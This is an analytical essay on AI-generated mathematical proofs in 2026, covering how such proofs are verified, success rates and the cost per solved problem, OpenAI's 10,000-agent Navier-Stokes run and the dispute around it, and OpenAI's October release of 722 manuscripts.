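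2. The developer publishes a full prose proof, but only its own staff and models have checked it. OpenAI's answer to question 2 was at this stage when the company still believed it, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI withdrew three proofs from its October release within days.

3. AI checkers from outside the developer find no error. How much this means depends on how often they catch known errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) provides a test for this, made from 16 second-round First Proof solutions on which the referees agreed. But only three of the 16 are correct, too few to show how often a checker rejects good proofs.

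4. Independent experts in the field read the whole proof and publish their reports, as in the later rounds of First Proof. Experts can still disagree, as they did about one of Aletheia's answers.

5. The proof passes journal review, and mathematicians understand it well enough to simplify or extend it. Lackenby's theorem has reached this grade.

6. Lean accepts a complete proof with no added axioms, but no independent expert has confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. A careful expert reading of a prose proof can be better evidence about that problem.

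7. Several independent checkers accept the formal proof, and experts confirm that its statement and definitions match the problem. The Riemann hypothesis reached this grade within about a day of the proof's release.

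## Counting the attempts and the cost

A proof that passes every check is correct however many attempts the system needed to find it. The number of attempts still matters for understanding how the system works and what to expect from it on another problem.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has the same chance p of producing a correct proof, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

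1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.002, or one success in 500 attempts on average, the formula gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 347 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

At first the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. After several hundred, each further attempt adds less, because an earlier one has probably succeeded already. The formula also requires a verifier that can pick out the correct proof. Lean can do this, but when so few attempts succeed, even a good model reviewer would accept more wrong prose proofs than right ones.

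### When attempts are not independent

Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they tend to try the same approaches and make the same mistakes. If a proof needs an idea that the model never produces, p is zero and a million attempts will fail. Software faults can also make every attempt fail, as when all 16 of h1's attempts at Erdős problem 125 timed out.

An average success rate doesn't show whether more attempts would solve more problems. A system that succeeds in one attempt out of 500 across a large collection of problems might have a 0.2% chance on every problem, in which case 1,000 attempts at each would solve about 86% of them. It might instead solve the same one in 500 problems every time and never solve the rest, so that 1,000 attempts at each would solve no more than one attempt would. Only repeated attempts at the same problems can distinguish these cases.

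The best published data of this kind come from Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open Erdős problems, looking for ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. The totals, including the first run, were:

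| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Astra succeeded in 14 of these 192 attempts, or 7%. If every attempt had a 7% chance whatever the problem, six successes out of six on a given problem would happen about once in seven million times. So the outcome depended mostly on the problem. Astra could solve two of them reliably and three some of the time. On the other 56 its chance was probably very low: if it had been even 1.7% per attempt on all of them, 172 attempts would have produced at least one success 95% of the time. (Budgets and agent settings varied, so these figures are rough.)

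Successful attempts at the same problem sometimes used different arguments. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same.

### Longer attempts and shared results

Ten thousand agents working for an hour write about as much as one agent working for 14 months. But the single agent can use everything it has learned so far, while ten thousand agents that share nothing each start from the beginning and stop after an hour. Running more attempts in parallel increases k in the formula, and making each attempt longer increases p. Four of Astra's 14 successes cost more than the standard $300, so a longer attempt can find proofs that a shorter one misses.

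The formula doesn't apply when agents share results. The workers in Danus build on one another's facts, so it makes more sense to count the whole run as one attempt and report its total size. Sharing can also do harm if every agent adopts the same bad plan, which is presumably why the prompt for 64 agents kept most of them from learning which approach was the favourite.

Feng and colleagues found that having Gemini Deep Think explore more ideas in parallel raised its score on olympiad-style problems only up to a point. With independent attempts and a perfect verifier, a model would eventually solve every problem it had any real chance of solving. Deep Think's attempts aren't independent and it has no such verifier, so the comparison is loose, but the plateau suggests that there were some problems the model couldn't solve however many attempts it made.

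On PhD-level exercises the curve had a similar shape, but the scores were much lower. Experts who assessed the model said its mistakes and fabrications made it less effective on long arguments. Feng and colleagues concluded that more computing alone would not be enough for research problems, and then built Aletheia.

A better model made a larger difference. The January 2026 version matched the July 2025 version's scores on olympiad-style problems with about a hundredth of the computing. With a very large amount of computing, it also solved problem six from the 2025 olympiad, which the earlier version had failed to solve, although solutions had been public for six months by then.

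### One success in 500 attempts

A system that succeeds once in 500 attempts is far better than blind chance. In the earlier example of a 100-step proof, a blind guess had a one in 10^200 chance of being right, and a thousand blind guesses would improve that to one in 10^197. The system's chance on a single attempt is more than 10^197 times better than a blind guess, and making a thousand attempts improves it by a further factor of about 430. Nearly all of the advantage comes from how the system chooses its steps, so a large number of attempts does not by itself show brute force.

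If a proof takes 100 equally hard steps and the system never goes back to correct one, a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt means it gets each step right about 94% of the time, because 0.94^100 is about 0.002.

However, blind chance is an easy standard to beat. The same success rate of one in 500 could come from a system that handles 99 routine steps perfectly and guesses the remaining one from 500 plausible ideas, which would be brute force at the step that matters most. To distinguish the two cases, readers would have to check whether the failed attempts go wrong in many places or all get stuck at the same step. Developers rarely publish enough failed attempts for this.

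What a system proved can sometimes help show whether it relied on brute force. Erdős problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two have this property. With 1, 2, 4 and 8, n is 4 and N is 8, which is half of 2^4. Erdős asked whether N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the answer is no by using matrices to construct sets in which N is as small a fraction of 2^n as desired. Testing sets one by one could not have settled the question, because no single set rules out every fixed fraction.

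A low success rate makes one success weak evidence that the system is reliable. After one success in 500 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 90 (a 95% confidence interval). For problems 548 and 571, where Astra succeeded once in three attempts, the interval runs from 1% to 91%. Even a well-measured rate on one problem is a poor guide to the rate on another, as the 172 failures show.

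### The cost per solved problem

The cost per solved problem is the total spending, including failures, divided by the number of problems solved. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each problem gets one attempt, the average is c / p. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. Astra's two successful attempts in that run cost only $218 and $247, so quoting those prices alone would understate the cost about fortyfold.

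Astra's attempts cost more than $220,000 in computing, or at least $44,000 for each of its five solutions. The 14 successful attempts account for about $4,600 of that, or 2%. AlphaProof Nexus's cost of a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem would likewise be about 40 times as high if its 344 failures were included and each cost as much as a success.

An average like $44,000 isn't what it would cost to solve a particular problem. Solving problem 74 costs about $160, since every attempt worked. For most of the others, nobody knows whether any amount of money would be enough.

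These figures also include the cost of writing the proof in Lean, which can be large. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May. The prose proof was 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the prose proof could cite. Comparing the cost of a Lean proof with that of a prose proof is therefore unfair to the Lean system.

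### Tokens, hours and dollars

Developers report the size of a search in tokens, hours or dollars, which are hard to convert into one another. Tokens come closest to measuring how much the model did, although an agent that rereads a long file at every turn uses many tokens without trying anything new. Hours are hard to interpret without knowing how many agents ran at once. The cost per hour varies even for one model on one set of problems, ranging from $9 to $22 for Astra's successful attempts.

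An attempt's dollar cost depends on token prices as well as the number of tokens used. When Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test, OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software calculated costs using the rates for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice as high, so attempts that stopped at a calculated cost of $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved Problem 1 during the main run, but the official score excludes it because the solution cost $405 at the correct prices.

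Outsiders who have only one of the three measures have to guess the others. OpenAI gave a figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result for its October release. Leech and colleagues estimated that this was equivalent to 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Terence Tao complained that in AI mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." In a well-known case on 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" by an internal version of Astra. They included a construction of "non-sofic" groups, whose existence had been a central open question in group theory, and new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. According to OpenAI, none of the ten problems had seen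 progress on its main result for at least a decade.

The announcement puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at "roughly $2,000 at Sol API rates". This most naturally means the total for all ten solutions, or about $200 each, though Willison (2026) took it as the cost of each one. At Astra's own later prices, the cost would be about twice as high. The $2,000 doesn't seem to include preparing the manuscripts, which people then did with the same model, or the Lean proofs, which the model wrote.

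OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of problems tried. The figures in circulation have very different origins:

| Claim | Origin | Did OpenAI state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten problems solved | The announcement | Yes |
| About $2,000 in tokens | The announcement | Yes |
| Failures on other major problems | Noam Brown of OpenAI | Not in the announcement; Brown gave no number |
| About 500 problems tried | A rumour | No |
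| A success rate of 45% | A post by Elliot Glazer | Not in the announcement |

The blogger thezvi includes Brown's comment among the reactions collected in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Brown added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem. The rumour reached Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, on 2 September, when theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on word from unnamed "inside sources" and calculated a success rate of about 2%. The 45% comes from Leech and colleagues, who link to Glazer's post and describe the figure as the rate from OpenAI's "earlier announcement". They don't say which announcement, and it's unclear whether Glazer was speaking for the company.

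If the 45% refers to the August results, OpenAI tried only about 22 problems. At $200 for every problem, solved or not, each solution would have cost about $440. If OpenAI tried 500 problems, each would have cost $10,000. Both success rates could be accurate if they count different things. OpenAI might have looked briefly at 500 problems and calculated the 45% from a shortlist. Choosing between these explanations would require a list of the problems tried.

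Even the lower rate would be poor evidence of brute force. Trying 500 problems helps a developer find the ones that suit its model, but the model still has to prove those. In the second round of First Proof, one attempt by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12, so $200 would pay for fewer than 20 such attempts. This assumes that the $2,000 covers the failed attempts at the ten solved problems, which is unclear from OpenAI's wording.

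The choice of problems also affects the rate. Thezvi recounts that within a day of the announcement, Levent Alpöge had solved five of the same ten problems with Claude Fable, using a generic prompt and no internet access. In the test by Adamczewski and Bloom, neither Claude Fable 5 nor its successor solved any of the 68 conjectures. The tests differed in budget and in whether the model had to use Lean, but much of the difference in results must come from the problems themselves. Alpöge's list contained only problems that another AI had just solved, whereas Bloom had chosen his for their difficulty and interest when all of them were still open.

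A published count can also need careful reading. The 68 conjectures cover 65 problems, because three are rival answers to one question and two are parts of another problem. Seven concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so one new idea might settle several. The nine Erdős statements that AlphaProof Nexus proved belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

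### How fast costs are falling

Any cost per solved problem soon goes out of date. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a solution that costs $10,000 now would cost less than $800 in a year.

The rate varies a great deal between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price of tokens from models of equal performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study in which the average spending per correct answer (c / p in the previous calculation) fell about 25-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only about threefold a year on the 2024 AIME, a harder contest for American school students. All these tests have known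 answers, and nobody seems to have measured the trend for open problems. Average spending per solution could even rise for open problems, as AI systems solve the easier ones and leave the harder ones.

Falling prices are weak evidence of reasoning, because cheaper chips or a price cut would reduce the cost of a brute-force search just as much. A fall in the computing needed for the same score is better evidence, such as the hundredfold reduction between the two versions of Deep Think. Some of that reduction could come from using less computing per token, but a drop that large in six months probably means that the newer model spent far less computing on approaches that fail.

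## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, about 4,000 times as many as Anthropic's model used for its August result on the zeros of the zeta function. Among recent proofs, this one is the obvious candidate for having been found by brute force.

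### The problem and the result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law to every small parcel of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the parcel's acceleration, where u is the velocity. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel: pressure differences (p is the pressure), friction with the neighbouring fluid (ν is the viscosity), and an outside force f, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. A second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed.

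Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks in the velocity or any of its rates of change, always stays smooth. If it doesn't, it develops a singularity, meaning here that the speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this, so the equations would stop describing them at a singularity. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but not that these solutions stay smooth.

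Proving any one of four statements settles the official problem. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always moves smoothly, in unlimited space or in a box that repeats in every direction. Under statements C and D, the motion can break down in the same two settings, for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force.

OpenAI's system proved C and D. In its example, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays bounded. The example works for every positive viscosity. A and B concern fluids with no outside force, so the result left both open.

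OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in the paper. Even if that is right, the theorem that Lean checked still holds, but the check is little evidence that the paper's proof is correct. Two mathematicians have since rewritten the paper's argument in a more readable form, and the second half appears in Lei and Ren (2026), *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*.

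### How the construction works

Any motion of an incompressible fluid satisfies the equations if one chooses the force f to make the two sides equal, so it is easy to write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the difficulty is to find one that needs only a smooth force. The individual terms in the equation can become infinite, but they have to cancel almost exactly.

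OpenAI's flow has a spinning column of fluid at its centre. Fluid spirals inward and speeds up, like a skater pulling in their arms, then leaves along the axis and makes room for more. Viscosity removes some of the spin, but not enough to stop the speed from rising. The column shrinks towards a single point, its radius slightly faster than its height.

If τ is the time left before the singularity, the radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and the highest speeds to τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number between 0 and 0.01. When the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius falls by a factor of 100 and the highest speeds rise by a factor of slightly more than 100. The column's energy still falls to roughly a hundredth, because its volume shrinks by a factor of about a million while the square of the speed grows by a factor of only about 10,000.

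In the ring-shaped region where this column meets the calmer fluid outside, the two flows don't fit together, and an external force that held them in place would have to become infinite.

The construction makes the fluid supply that force itself by adding ripples that carry momentum even though their velocities average zero. Suppose half the fluid in a ring moves outward at speed 1 and circles faster than average by 1, while the other half moves inward at speed 1 and circles slower than average by 1. The outward velocity and the extra circling velocity each average zero, but their product is 1 in both halves (1 × 1 and −1 × −1), so the ripples carry spin outward. Two families of ripples with different patterns can transport both spin and vertical momentum in the amounts needed to cancel the infinite part of the force.

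A tiny outside force starts each pulse of ripples. The difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid makes the pulse grow, and viscosity later damps it. The pulses become finer and shorter as the singularity approaches, and a series of corrections removes the remaining errors. Farther out, the fluid circles the axis and needs no force, so the flow can fade to nothing at a distance without disturbing the column.

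The construction looks much more like reasoning than like a list of cases, since each part deals with a problem that the previous part created. Some of the ingredients were already known. For example, Daneri and Székelyhidi had used oscillations to produce a chosen internal force in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Mathematicians complain that the paper is so hard to read that it teaches them little. Readers also can't tell from the finished construction how many others the agents tried first.

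### How OpenAI ran the agents

Most of what outsiders know about the run comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they ran the model on all the open ones and a few other major problems.

The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI gave some groups statements A and B, and others C and D.

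OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents proved that they can, which surprised the researchers. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and put the Euler solution in their prompts. When a further trained version of the model became available, the agents switched to it.

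The staff encouraged different groups to explore different approaches. They later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

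Because the agents shared results, the run was closer to one very large attempt than to 10,000 independent ones. People partly guided the run by choosing the warm-up problem, judging which target was promising and deciding when to combine the groups' ideas. OpenAI's account leaves out how many groups there were, how the agents checked one another's claims before the Lean stage, and how many approaches failed.

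### What 130 billion tokens can and can't do

| | Navier–Stokes | All problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | About 130 billion | About 300 billion |
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| NPR's estimate of the cost | $6–10 million | $15–20 million |

Dividing 130 billion tokens among 10,000 agents gives 13 million each. Over 88 hours, that is about 41 tokens a second, a believable speed for one copy of a large model. But the biggest group probably didn't run that long. If most of its agents started after the Euler solution, they had at most 38 hours and would have needed to write about 95 tokens a second.

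The agents sent about one message per 48,000 tokens. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote about that many tokens for each problem it solved in the second round of First Proof, so an agent could do substantial work between messages.

If a page takes 1,000 tokens, the run produced enough text for roughly 800,000 drafts of the 166-page paper. Blind enumeration would need far more, since two steps with 1,000 possible moves each already allow a million combinations. In the model of Barkeshli and colleagues, a search that finds a 1,000-step proof within 800,000 drafts has about 1.014 effective choices per step.

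The agents also wrote far more than any mathematician does. Someone who filled ten pages every working day for 40 years would produce about 100 million tokens, and the agents produced 1,300 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because their count probably includes their working, while most of a mathematician's thinking is never written down.

The arithmetic doesn't rule out brute force at individual steps. Agents usually work on pieces of a proof, and the same 130 billion tokens would be enough for about 800,000 versions of each page. If the construction depended on an idea that an agent would have only once in 10,000 tries, the agents could well have found it in a run of this size, as long as one of them recognised its value.

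The Euler result is better evidence that the model chose its steps well. It took a hundred agents 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. At 41 tokens a second, the agents would have written about 700 million tokens, which would cost around $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. That is still a lot of search, but it is under 1% of the larger run, and the Euler problem was also famous. OpenAI's October release, which came from single agents, tests more directly whether a swarm is necessary.

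The dollar figures are rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, and the calculations leave out what the agents read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) based its estimates on the price of OpenAI's most advanced public model. By Willison's calculation, 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", which is consistent with both estimates.

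The other problems took about 170 billion tokens, more than half of the total. In its announcement, OpenAI reports just one success besides Navier–Stokes, the Euler proof, and none on the other five open Millennium problems. Counting the failures, solving one Millennium problem cost at least $15 million by NPR's estimate. But OpenAI moved the agents off the other five before those problems got a full trial. Alpöge and Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 11 weeks later.

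### A problem that was close to falling

Experts already expected someone to solve this problem soon. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

"Ten years ago nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes," the mathematician Diego Córdoba says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion began to shift in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found that fluid without viscosity could develop a singularity in a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. By 2026, someone working on the problem had good reason to look for a singularity and spend little time on statements A and B.

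Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had also developed a way to build singularities with an outside force. Tao (2026) describes the strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*. It starts from a well-behaved flow and force, then adds a small, rapid ripple that makes the flow more violent near the chosen time but hardly changes the force. Repeating this with ever finer ripples produces a singularity in the limit. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the prize problem requires a smooth force and theirs was not smooth.

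On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released AI-assisted proofs that used smooth forces for three simpler sets of equations, including the Euler equations in three dimensions. Tao wrote that their method had "a high likelihood of also extending to Navier-Stokes". Another group released a promising numerical candidate for an unforced Euler singularity at the same time. Tao (2026) called the timing a coincidence.

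The agents therefore started with papers that had already ruled out many approaches. Their success is weaker evidence that agents can solve problems for which nobody has a promising strategy. Still, many experts had access to the same papers and had not finished the proof, so the remaining work was not routine.

### The dispute over Alpöge and Buckmaster's work

The rumours that prompted OpenAI's run were about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used models from OpenAI and other companies in their research. They had a Lean-verified proof for the forced Euler equations by 22 August and were rewriting it when word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes someone tipped OpenAI off to their approach. He cited circumstantial evidence and added that the agents might have been the ones with the knowledge. He has also asked whether the pair's private material in Codex played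 a part.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it. It adds that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. The company says it contacted the pair on or after 6 September, when its own proof was complete, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It also says it offered to show them all its prompts.

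The two sides also disagree about credit. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI mathematician, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for Anthropic. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck's denial and his apology for one remark. The dispute over credit has no bearing on how the agents found the proof.

The similarity of the methods matters more. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to the pair's, while its Euler proof used totally different means. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". Each view is partly right. Both methods use a smooth force and ever finer ripples. But in the strategy of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, the ripples themselves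 make the flow singular, while in OpenAI's construction the shrinking column makes it singular and the ripples keep the force smooth.

What the run says about reasoning depends on which account is true:

- If OpenAI's account is complete, the agents found the construction using the official problem, published papers and their own Euler proof. They didn't need a leak to think of using a force, because statements C and D mention one. OpenAI's Euler paper cites the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, although the history section of its Navier–Stokes paper leaves them out. This account would be the best case for reasoning, though the amount of search was still enormous.

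- If only the rumour had an effect, it told OpenAI where to spend its money and perhaps persuaded it not to give up. A rumour can't supply a lemma, so the agents would deserve the same credit for the proof. But the cost would be a poor guide to problems that nobody has reason to think are solvable soon.

- If a description of the pair's method reached OpenAI's staff and shaped the prompts, people made what may have been the most valuable decision in the search. The agents would still have had to extend the method to Navier–Stokes, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had not done. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of those equations.

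- If the pair's drafts entered the training data, the model might have recalled some of the argument. This would do most damage to the case for reasoning. Even so, drafts about easier equations could not have contained the whole proof.

An independent review of the prompts and logs could test the first three explanations, but testing the last would require a search of the training data. The evidence for a leak is circumstantial, and the published literature is enough to explain why the agents tried adding a force. Before most of the agents turned to Navier–Stokes, they had also solved the unforced Euler problem, which the pair had not yet done. A leak seems unnecessary to explain the result, but given OpenAI's own caveat about training data, nobody can rule out some help from one.

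### The November proof without a force

OpenAI's construction can't settle the case many mathematicians cared most about, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that the construction's force can't vanish near the singularity. The force can't be analytic there either, meaning that a power series can't describe it around every point. The same limits apply to any construction that shares two main features with OpenAI's and has a similarly well-behaved force.

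On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations develop a singularity with no outside force, which contradicts statements A and B. They took a different route, and *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes it as one of the expected ones. They first use a computer to find an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also released a readable proof for the unforced Euler equations and a Lean version of it.

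The Navier–Stokes paper is 79 pages long, and its Lean code is about 600,000 lines. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that the Lean proof assumes the numerical solution exists, and that the pair had not released the file containing it by 21 November. Lean has therefore checked only that the singularity follows if a suitable numerical solution exists. A separate computation has to establish that it does, and others can't repeat that computation until they have the file.

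The pair, two experts who had worked on related equations for about a year, used Claude throughout, so the stronger result also depended heavily on AI. It shows that OpenAI's swarm of 10,000 agents was not the only way to reach a Navier–Stokes singularity. Neither Tao nor Faisal says how many agents or tokens the pair used, so the result may still have required a lot of search.

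## What one agent can do: OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, a month after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same internal model. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that they fall into 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The release is the closest available control for the swarm of 10,000 agents, because it used roughly the same model with most of the search removed.

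### How close this comes to a controlled test

A proper control would give one agent and a swarm the same problems and the same version of the model. The October results differ from the Navier–Stokes run in both respects. The model was only eight days into its training when the swarm finished its proof. It had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI probably kept training it after the swarm's run, so the single agents may have been stronger than the agents in the swarm. Their success on other problems doesn't show that one agent could have solved Navier–Stokes.

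Even so, the outcome is far from what volume alone would produce. Suppose 10,000 independent agents had a 50% chance of solving a typical problem, purely because they made so many attempts. One agent's chance would be about 0.007%, so assigning one agent to each of 4,000 such problems would probably produce no solutions. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and got hundreds of solutions. Many of the problems must have been easier than Navier–Stokes, but the gap between the expected and actual results is very large.

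### What "one agent" can hide

"One agent, one prompt" describes what a person sent and what came back, but not the computing in between. ChatGPT Pro spends extra computing on each answer, and a service like that can run several attempts in parallel and return only the best. OpenAI's 2025 olympiad system used several agents and a lot of parallel computing.

Leech and colleagues' estimate of 1 to 20 million tokens per result gives a rough limit on how many copies of the model could have worked on each one. One copy writing 100 tokens a second produces about 1.1 million tokens in three hours, so producing 20 million in that time would take nearly 20 copies. If 10,000 agents shared 20 million tokens, each could write only about 2,000, or two pages. Leech and colleagues conclude that swarms of that size are ruled out, which is right for the average result. But a few results could still have come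 from very large runs, because a single result that took 500 hours would raise the average across 372 results by only about 80 minutes.

One agent can also search a great deal by itself. A run of 1 to 20 million tokens uses 20 to 400 times as many tokens as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used on each problem it solved in the second round of First Proof. The agent could have tried and dropped dozens of approaches before it found one that worked.

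Some results also depend on work from other runs. One paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem that asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof relies on two other new results from the same release. If separate runs proved those results, the computing used for this paper is only part of what the answer required.

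It's also unclear whether OpenAI ran each prompt only once. If it ran every prompt five times and kept any success, a 9.3% success rate per problem would mean about 1.9% per run, assuming the problems were equally hard. "Nearly every" also allows exceptions, and Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, describes OpenAI's claim as covering "most results".

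### How many problems the model solved

Unlike in August, OpenAI gave the number of problems it tried, about 4,000. The main counts from the first week are these:

| What was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Families of results | 372 | 9.3% of the problems tried |
| Families described as full solutions | About 234 | 63% of families |
| Families that settle special cases | About 100 | 27% of families |
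| Families that are counterexamples | 78 | 21% of families |
| Manuscripts with the main result in Lean | 300 | 42% of the 719 left after withdrawals |

The headline rate of 9.3% includes partial results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 results as either resolving an open problem or making substantial progress on one. The rate for full solutions alone is about 5.9%. Both rates are approximate because one family may answer several of the questions OpenAI posed.

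The 42% Lean figure is a share of manuscripts, not of problems, and comes from Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. It may be too high, because according to the post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If the same fraction applies to all 300 manuscripts with Lean code, Lean has checked the main theorem of about 260, or 36% of all manuscripts. But OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them, so the share has probably risen since October.

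Bolzano, the system that ran several provers and a verifier on each problem, solved about 200 open problems out of a similar total. The October model solved roughly as many in full and made partial progress on over a hundred more, mostly with one agent per problem. The comparison is only loose because the two lists of problems were different.

### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after posting them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes all three failures to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

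Together that makes 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but the count was taken after only four days, so it mostly reflects how little people had read. OpenAI itself warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers on computer science, combinatorics and related subjects.

Even small weaknesses in OpenAI's own checking could let many wrong results into the release, because the model failed on so many problems. If it produced a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and OpenAI's review mistakenly passed 1% of these, the release would contain about 36 wrong results, or roughly one in ten. A complete Lean proof of the main theorem would expose such a result, but more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean proof in the first week. The risk is lower if the model usually reported that it had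 failed, as Aletheia did on four of the First Proof questions.

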